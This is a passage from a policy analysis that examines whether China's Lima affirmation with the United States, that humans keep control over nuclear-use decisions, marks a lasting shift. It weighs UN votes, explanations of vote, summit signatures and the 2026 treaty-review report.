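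Treasury officials also lack the knowledge and authority to carry out the Lima sentence. To discuss the rule that no single AI model may interpret both of the sensors that confirm an attack, for example, the American side would need officers from Strategic Command and the people who run the warning satellites. China would need someone who could speak for the Central Military Commission. Bessent and He Lifeng could not describe or change the procedures for confirming an attack, and secrecy rules might prevent their staff from learning how those procedures work.

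Agreeing on high-level principles requires less expertise than implementing them. Sullivan, who was not a military officer, negotiated the Lima sentence with a foreign minister, and a Treasury secretary could secure a similar one. The present arrangement could therefore plausibly lead the two governments to repeat that sentence or to put in writing the wider rule that Bessent described. Implementation would require defence officials, who could meet through the military channels that Hegseth and Dong discussed, the work on crisis communications, or the promised dialogue with Russia. AI is not publicly on the agenda of any of these.

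Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to leave decisions on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to that meeting.

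## What China has said and voted for in other forums since Lima

The United States had been asking China to affirm human control of nuclear weapons before both governments did so in Lima. If the affirmation reflected a new Chinese policy, China should also have acted on it in forums with a wider audience, such as the United Nations and reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statement might appear only in the two governments' accounts of the meeting if Xi was mainly making a concession to Biden.

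If the Lima statement marked a real shift in China's position, China would repeat the sentence on human control without being asked, much as it repeats its no-first-use pledge. It would also support international texts that contain the sentence and start to explain what the sentence covers, such as whether it applies to software in a warning centre. If the statement was a one-off concession, China would return to its older, more general language about military AI, withhold support from texts that build on the Lima wording, and leave "human control" undefined.

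Under both predictions, China would not disown the sentence, because doing so would embarrass Xi and alarm other governments for no gain. The lack of a retraction is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

### The General Assembly's resolution

The clearest test came in autumn 2025 in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament drafts before the full General Assembly does. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July on a draft about AI in nuclear command, and submitted it in October. The UN General Assembly's record lists six original sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons: Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta.

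The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the Lima sentence. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the affirmation by China and the United States to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and urges "other similar explicit declarations".

The Assembly's quotation is accurate, but the words around it slightly change its meaning. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to" maintain human control, while the Assembly credited them with an affirmation "to" maintain it, which is closer to a promise. The Assembly also placed the affirmation in the context of military AI, a link that the English sentence does not make by itself.

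The next paragraph of the preamble notes France and the United Kingdom's broader formula on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but does not mention that the United States shares it.

The numbered paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's demands, go much further than the Lima sentence:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
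2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform other governments voluntarily about how they carry this out, without prejudice to national security.
3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on its agenda for the following year.

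These paragraphs would cover several cases that the Lima sentence leaves open. Software that classifies a radar track or ranks a leader's options is part of nuclear command, so people would have to control and oversee it. A government with an automatic retaliation system would struggle to publish the policy in the second paragraph, because its system would begin a launch by itself when its sensors detected set conditions.

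The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN voting record. The resolution is not legally binding. RSIS points out that no nuclear-armed state supported it: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

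The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, and China abstained on both. A paragraph in the preamble on the technical weaknesses of AI, including "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs) and biases, passed by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions. The fourth numbered paragraph, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda, passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

No delegation requested a separate vote on the paragraph that quotes the Lima sentence, though any could have, so China never had to support or reject the quotation by itself. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the UN, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on this draft. It does not list China, which did request votes on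 a Japanese draft about nuclear disarmament at the same session. China therefore knew how to object to a paragraph but did not object to this one.

### China's explanation

China's delegate explained the abstention after the committee's vote. The UN produced its English transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), with speech-recognition software, so individual words may be slightly wrong. According to the transcript, China had consistently advocated "people-centered military AI" and had always maintained the "absolute safety and security, reliability and controllability of nuclear weapons". The delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks, but gave two reasons for withholding support:

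- Some paragraphs "unduly emphasize" the security risks of military AI.
- The draft touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command and did not adequately address the legitimate concerns of all parties, particularly nuclear-weapon states.

The wording on control is broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to the weapons as a whole, not just to the decision to use them. It is also vaguer, because "controllability" does not specify that a human is in control. A general could call a missile controllable because it reliably follows a computer's commands. "People-centered" does refer to humans, but the phrase concerns military AI in general and does not give anyone the final say. China did not repeat the Lima sentence, although the draft under discussion quoted it.

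The two reasons are more informative because they bear on why China might have wanted the Lima sentence to be so short. The complaint about sensitive issues is consistent with wanting to keep its command system secret. The complaint about overemphasised risks would also fit a wish to stay free to use AI in warning and advice, since a government that thinks a text exaggerates the dangers of military AI presumably sees uses for it. China gave these reasons for a different text, almost a year after Lima, so they do not prove what its negotiators wanted in 2024. But they are an official explanation, which Beijing never gave for declining the Seoul document.

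China's position on another draft is evidence for the secrecy motive. The day before the vote, its delegate criticised Japan's disarmament draft for its wording on nuclear transparency, among other things. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), he complained that some countries were trying to turn transparency measures into uniform standards, and argued that each state should apply them voluntarily and according to its own conditions. China said it would vote against the paragraphs concerned. A government with that view would probably also dislike a request to publish its policy on AI in nuclear command, even though the Mexican draft left much of this voluntary.

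### What the other nuclear powers said

China's abstention is not strong evidence against a policy shift, because states that believed in human control did not vote for the resolution either. France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, said the three could not support the text because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same statement, France restated their "longstanding commitment" to human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions. The Trump administration therefore voted against the resolution while endorsing a broader principle than the Lima sentence.

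An abstention is milder than a vote against, so it would be unfair to conclude that China had gone back on the sentence. RSIS considers China's reasoning similar to that of the other recognised nuclear powers. China's complaint about overstated risks does resemble the Western objection, but the Western governments also told the committee what they still supported, while China described its general approach and did not mention who should decide on nuclear use.

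Pakistan is a better comparison because it also has nuclear weapons and abstained on the whole text. Its delegate complained that the draft dealt only with nuclear command, although AI could cause escalation in other ways, and that it overlooked differences in how much nuclear-armed states disclose. But the delegate also said that decisions on using nuclear weapons "should only be taken by humans", and Pakistan voted for both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. China could have done the same without accepting the rest of the resolution, and it had already affirmed the principle in public.

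China's abstention on the agenda paragraph is harder to explain as an effort to protect its secrets, because the paragraph only provided for the Assembly to discuss the subject again. Mexico had stressed that its draft created no new mechanism and cost nothing. The abstention is consistent with the Lima statement, which promised no further work, though other nuclear powers also had reasons to keep the subject out of the Assembly.

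The contrast with Russia is the best evidence in China's favour. The Russian delegate called the initiative premature, argued that discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and objected that governments had no shared understanding of "human control". He urged other delegations to vote against the draft. China abstained instead, and did not repeat Russia's complaint about the concept of human control. Sullivan believed that China had distanced itself a little from Moscow by accepting the Lima sentence, and some of that distance remained in October 2025. But India and Pakistan also abstained, without having made any agreement with Biden, so China could have abstained without the Lima sentence.

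### Where China did vote yes

China does not avoid UN work on military AI or on technical nuclear subjects in general. On the same day as the nuclear command resolution, the Assembly adopted a broader one on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China presumably voted in favour, since the United Nations does not list it among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained. The resolution provided for informal exchanges in Geneva on the opportunities and risks of military AI.

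The United States opposed the wider resolution too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Beijing was therefore more willing than Washington to discuss military AI at the UN, as long as the subject was not nuclear command.

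China also voted to create a group of 21 scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, although it abstained on two paragraphs of the resolution. It told the committee that effective verification makes treaty compliance more credible. The group will begin meeting in 2027 to study verification methods for a future agreement. It will not inspect Chinese forces or ask how China's command system works.

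The difference between these votes suggests that Beijing's objection was specific to nuclear command. The Lima sentence may have been acceptable because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and left out the systems that lead up to it. If so, Lima was close to the limit of what China would support on this subject rather than the first of several broader statements.

### China's own papers

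China's votes depend on how other governments word the texts, so its own documents should be better evidence of its position. The foreign ministry's April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI repeated its 2021 rule about "relevant weapon systems" and mentioned neither Lima nor nuclear weapons. If the ministry had wanted other governments to know about a new nuclear policy, it could have added a clause saying that the rule covered nuclear weapons.

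When China wants to be known for a nuclear principle, it repeats it, as it has done with its no-first-use pledge for decades, whether or not Washington was interested. It restated that pledge in its November 2025 arms control white paper, between the committee's vote and the Assembly's. It did not repeat the Lima sentence in its April submission or its October explanation, both of which concerned military AI.

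Repeating the sentence would show that Beijing wanted to be held to it by governments other than the United States, though it would not prove that China was keeping to it. Such repetition would be relevant to the modest claim that Lima changed what China was willing to say about its nuclear weapons.

### The summit in Spain and the treaty review

The third summit on responsible military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a document setting out 20 principles, but China and the United States did not.

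China's decision not to sign, like its decision in Seoul, is weak evidence of its view of any one principle. The evidence is weaker than in Seoul because most of the countries present also did not sign, including the United States, which had asked China for the Lima sentence. If China's position had really shifted, it might have been somewhat more likely to sign, but a government that fully accepted human control over nuclear use could still have had many reasons not to.

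The Non-Proliferation Treaty review, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was a more natural place to discuss nuclear decisions. Perry World House reports that it ended without an agreed outcome document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. This failure reveals little about China's view of AI, because the chair writes such drafts to find wording that every government can accept. A clause in a draft is therefore not a Chinese commitment, and a missing clause may reflect another state's objection.

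China's national report to the conference is more useful. It describes "highly centralized" command under the Central Military Commission. The report goes further than the Lima sentence because it specifies who commands and covers changes in alert, but it is also narrower, because identifying the body that gives orders does not set a rule for what machines may do before or after it gives them.

The Lima statement also contributed little to this account, since China's 2008 defence white paper had already described its nuclear missile force going on alert if the country came under nuclear threat. The 2026 report is therefore some evidence that China is willing to describe its chain of command publicly, but not that it began doing so because of the sentence on human control.

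The five recognised nuclear powers could have discussed AI more privately among themselves, which would have met Russia's objection and perhaps some of China's. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, telling the treaty conference that the United States had provided "detailed proposals" to Russia and China and among the five. Yeaw said they covered transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. AI could come under risk reduction, but he did not mention it, and diplomatic sources could not confirm that Washington had delivered a written proposal, so there is no Chinese answer to compare with the Lima sentence.

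### Scoring the two predictions

The table compares China's wording and votes with the Lima sentence and with what each prediction would lead one to expect.

| Occasion | What China said or did | Scope compared with Lima | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN submission, April 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control | Wider if it includes nuclear weapons; otherwise does not overlap | One-off concession |
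| Quotation of the Lima sentence in the UN draft, October 2025 | Did not request a separate vote | The same, apart from the missing "the need to" | Both; slightly favours a shift |
| Vote on the UN resolution, October 2025 | Abstained | The resolution is much wider | Both |
| Vote on returning to the subject in 2026 | Abstained | No rule on human control | One-off concession, weakly |
| Explanation of vote, October 2025 | "Controllability of nuclear weapons" | Covers more, but does not mention a human decision | One-off concession |
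| Summit in Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | The document covers military AI in general | Both |
| Report to the treaty review, April 2026 | "Highly centralized" command under the commission | Wider on who commands and on alert; narrower on machines | Both |

The record fits a one-off concession somewhat better than a settled policy, mostly because China did not mention the Lima sentence in its explanation of vote. The abstention is weaker evidence, because China might well have abstained on a much broader text even if it had adopted the sentence as policy. In that case, though, it would probably have mentioned the sentence in its explanation, as Pakistan and the Western powers mentioned their own versions of the principle.

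The omission is still only modest evidence against a real shift. Suppose someone thought a real shift and a one-off concession equally likely before the UN debate, and expected China to leave the sentence out of its explanation half the time after a real shift and 85 per cent of the time after a one-off concession. The omission would then lower the probability of a real shift from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, but only quite extreme ones would make a five-minute speech about several resolutions decisive. The delegate may have seen no need to repeat a sentence that the draft already quoted.

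Other governments have begun to use the sentence, whether or not China promotes it. Australia told the committee that it appreciated the draft's support for the "existing commitments" of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. "Commitments" is stronger than anything Biden and Xi published, and an Australian speech cannot bind China. But the more often other states cite the sentence this way, the more awkward it becomes for China to abandon it. A follow-up resolution would give those states another chance to cite it, although the agenda item does not oblige anyone to propose one.

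China's reticence is also a problem for the view that the Lima sentence merely described an old practice and required no concession. If so, China could easily have repeated it in New York and gained some goodwill from the 118 states that supported the resolution. Perhaps nobody in Beijing thought it worth the trouble, or perhaps officials expected that repeating it would lead other governments to ask which systems it covers and how China makes sure that people stay in control.
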